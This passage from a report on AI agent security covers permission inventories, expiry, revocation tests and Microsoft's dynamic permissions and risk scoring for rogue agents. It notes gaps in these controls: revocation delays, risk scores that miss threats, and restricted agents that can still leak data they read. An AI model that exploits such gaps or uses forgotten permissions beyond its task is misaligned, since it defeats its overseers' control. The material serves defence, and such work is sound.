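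A slower process is supposed to catch this. If an agent leases the same permission in most of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. If the agent stops using a baseline permission, the system suggests removing it. The owner makes both decisions, because frequent use shows that a permission is useful but not that it is safe to hold permanently. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a series of reasonable additions to the baseline, each approved by the owner, could still give the agent too much authority.

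### A routine for keeping permissions current

A company can control much of the growth in an agent's permissions with an inventory, reviews, expiry dates and tests, without a new pricing system.

#### An inventory with owners

The inventory should record why each permission exists and who answers for it. For the support agent, part of it might look like this:

| Permission | Reason | Owner | Last used | Decision |
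|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Answer customers | Support manager | Today | Renew for 90 days |
| Refund up to $50 | Correct billing errors | Finance manager | Yesterday | Renew for 30 days |
| Export all customer records | Move to a new records system | An employee who has left | 19 months ago | Remove |
| Read tax statements | Answer questions each January | Finance manager | 10 months ago | Remove, then grant for one month each January |

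The last two rows show why the date of last use isn't enough. A rule that removed any permission idle for 90 days would treat both the same, although the agent will need one of them again. Recent use can mislead too, because an attacker's use of a forgotten permission would make it look necessary.

The list also has to cover what the identity system doesn't show, such as "always allow" rules, keys stored on machines where agents run, and approvals saved in the agent's memory. When a permission's owner changes jobs or leaves, the company should name a new owner or suspend the permission. Microsoft likewise advises companies to adjust people's access when they join, leave or switch roles.

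#### Review after a change

A yearly review can miss a change that makes an agent dangerous the next day. Three kinds of change should prompt an immediate review:

1. **A tool changes.** A new tool can complete a harmful combination with the old ones. An update to an existing tool can do the same, so the company should compare each connector's current list of tools with the list it approved.
2. **A data source changes.** If an internal agent starts reading messages from customers, it gains exposure to untrusted input. Under the Rule of Two, an agent that already had the other two properties would then need supervision.
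3. **The agent gains autonomy.** If staff stop approving the support agent's emails, its permissions stay the same but its blast radius grows.

The third is the easiest to overlook because no access record changes. Wang and colleagues found that what people could see, stop or undo in the incidents they studied depended on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. Companies choose this amount when they deploy an agent, and they can change it with one setting.

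#### Expiry by default

An expiry date removes a forgotten permission that would otherwise stay until someone revoked it. Microsoft recommends replacing access keys every 90 days, but in its assessments, over 45% of organisations using Amazon's cloud had keys they had not replaced for at least six months.

Making permissions expire creates work for the owners who must renew them. If a company had 200 agents with 15 permissions each, and all 3,000 permissions expired every 90 days, owners would face about 12,000 renewals a year, or about 400 hours of work at two minutes each. Automatically renewing every permission an agent has used would save that time, but it would also renew any that an attacker was using.

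Permissions that could do more harm should expire sooner. Permission to read public documentation could last a year, while permission to delete records could last for a single task. The company should warn owners before an important permission lapses, and name a second person who can renew it. Otherwise the support agent might stop working because a permission lapsed while the finance manager was on holiday.

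#### Tests that revocation works

As Cline's staff discovered, a management page can show no active tokens while an exposed one still works. A test should therefore try the credential itself. For the support agent, the company could use a test account and do the following:

1. Start a task that uses the main agent, its billing sub-agent and a scheduled job.
2. Revoke the main agent's access and note the time.
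3. Keep sending harmless requests by every route, including directly with the old token.
4. Record when each connected system accepts its last request.
5. Restore the agent from a backup and check that its old access doesn't come back.

The fifth step matters because, as *Always-On Agents* warns, restoring an agent can also restore authority it had already used up or lost.

The delay matters more for agents than for people because agents work faster. If a system takes five minutes to recognise a revocation and the agent makes ten requests a second, 3,000 requests could still succeed. One proposal in the survey limits the number of operations an agent can perform before the system checks its authority again. With a limit of 20, at most 20 requests would succeed after a revocation, however fast the agent worked.

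Revoking an agent's access to a document doesn't delete what the agent has already copied. After revoking access, the company should check for copies by asking the agent a question that only the document answers. If the agent answers correctly, the text may remain in its memory, a summary or a search index.

### Microsoft's dynamic permissions

In October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that change an agent's access while it works. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents them as part of the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription and the security system Project Perception. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft calls such agents "agentic insiders" because their existing access to a company's data and tools makes them an internal risk.

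*Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these controls give an agent access for each task and remove some of it as the agent's assessed risk rises. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes possible responses that include blocking the agent from making changes, requiring a person to step in and shutting the agent down. According to *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (EconoTimes, 2026), an agent could keep reading data after losing the right to change it, so a company could restrict the agent without ending its work.

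That intermediate setting would suit an agent that has started making odd changes to customer records. It would work much less well for a suspected leak, because an agent that can still read confidential data may be able to pass it on if any outgoing route stays open.

Granting access for each task prevents permission creep because each permission ends with its task. Risk scoring responds to suspicious behaviour, so it may not reveal the support agent's forgotten export right until someone uses it. By then, the agent could have exported every record in a single request. Risk scores can also miss real threats or raise false alarms, and a false alarm in the middle of a task could leave the work half finished.

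Elastic least privilege also adjusts authority during a task, but it uses fixed rules about what the agent holds and what its session has gathered, so an owner can predict when it will refuse a request. A risk score can respond to behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for, though its decisions are harder to predict. A company could use fixed rules to block forbidden combinations and risk scores to tighten access further.

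EconoTimes also reports that Microsoft is expanding its discovery feature to 60 types of agent that run on users' own machines. This should help with the inventory, since a company can't review an agent it doesn't know about.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes regular privilege reviews in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, and lets each organisation choose how often to hold them. An interval that suits employees may be too long for an agent whose tools change every week. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. It attributes this risk to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. These causes are close to the three changes that should prompt a review.

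### What tighter permissions cost users

Tighter permissions make more work, and much of it falls on the people who use agents. If an employee gave an agent 50 tasks a day, each with six steps, and had to approve a lease for every step, they would get 300 prompts a day. They would probably switch some of the prompts off, and an "always allow" rule would bring back the permission growth that the leases had stopped.

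Leases are therefore practical only if software issues most of them. Granite does this by checking each step against rules that a developer reviewed beforehand, without interrupting the job. It needed no changes to the workflows, and in tests on 46 repositories it broke only one job, which it blocked by design. But software builds follow a fixed script, so the permissions they need are much easier to list in advance than those an agent needs.

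Strict rules also block some legitimate work. Under elastic least privilege, the ceiling would stop a developer's agent from moving private code into a public repository, because the session would have all three forbidden properties. Parkinson and colleagues would require the owner to approve an exception, or a trusted process to clean the code and hand it to a separate session. An attacker could also use up an agent's budget, which would stop its real work without exposing any data.

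Removing unused permissions takes the least work and causes the least disruption. Removing the support agent's old export right affects no customer and takes a few minutes, while leaving it puts every customer's record at risk. A company with limited time should start with unused permissions, then set expiry dates on powerful ones that are still in use. It can put off leases for individual steps until its software can predict what agents need without stopping them too often. It can check whether expiry is too strict by counting how often agents lose a permission and have to ask for it back within a few days.
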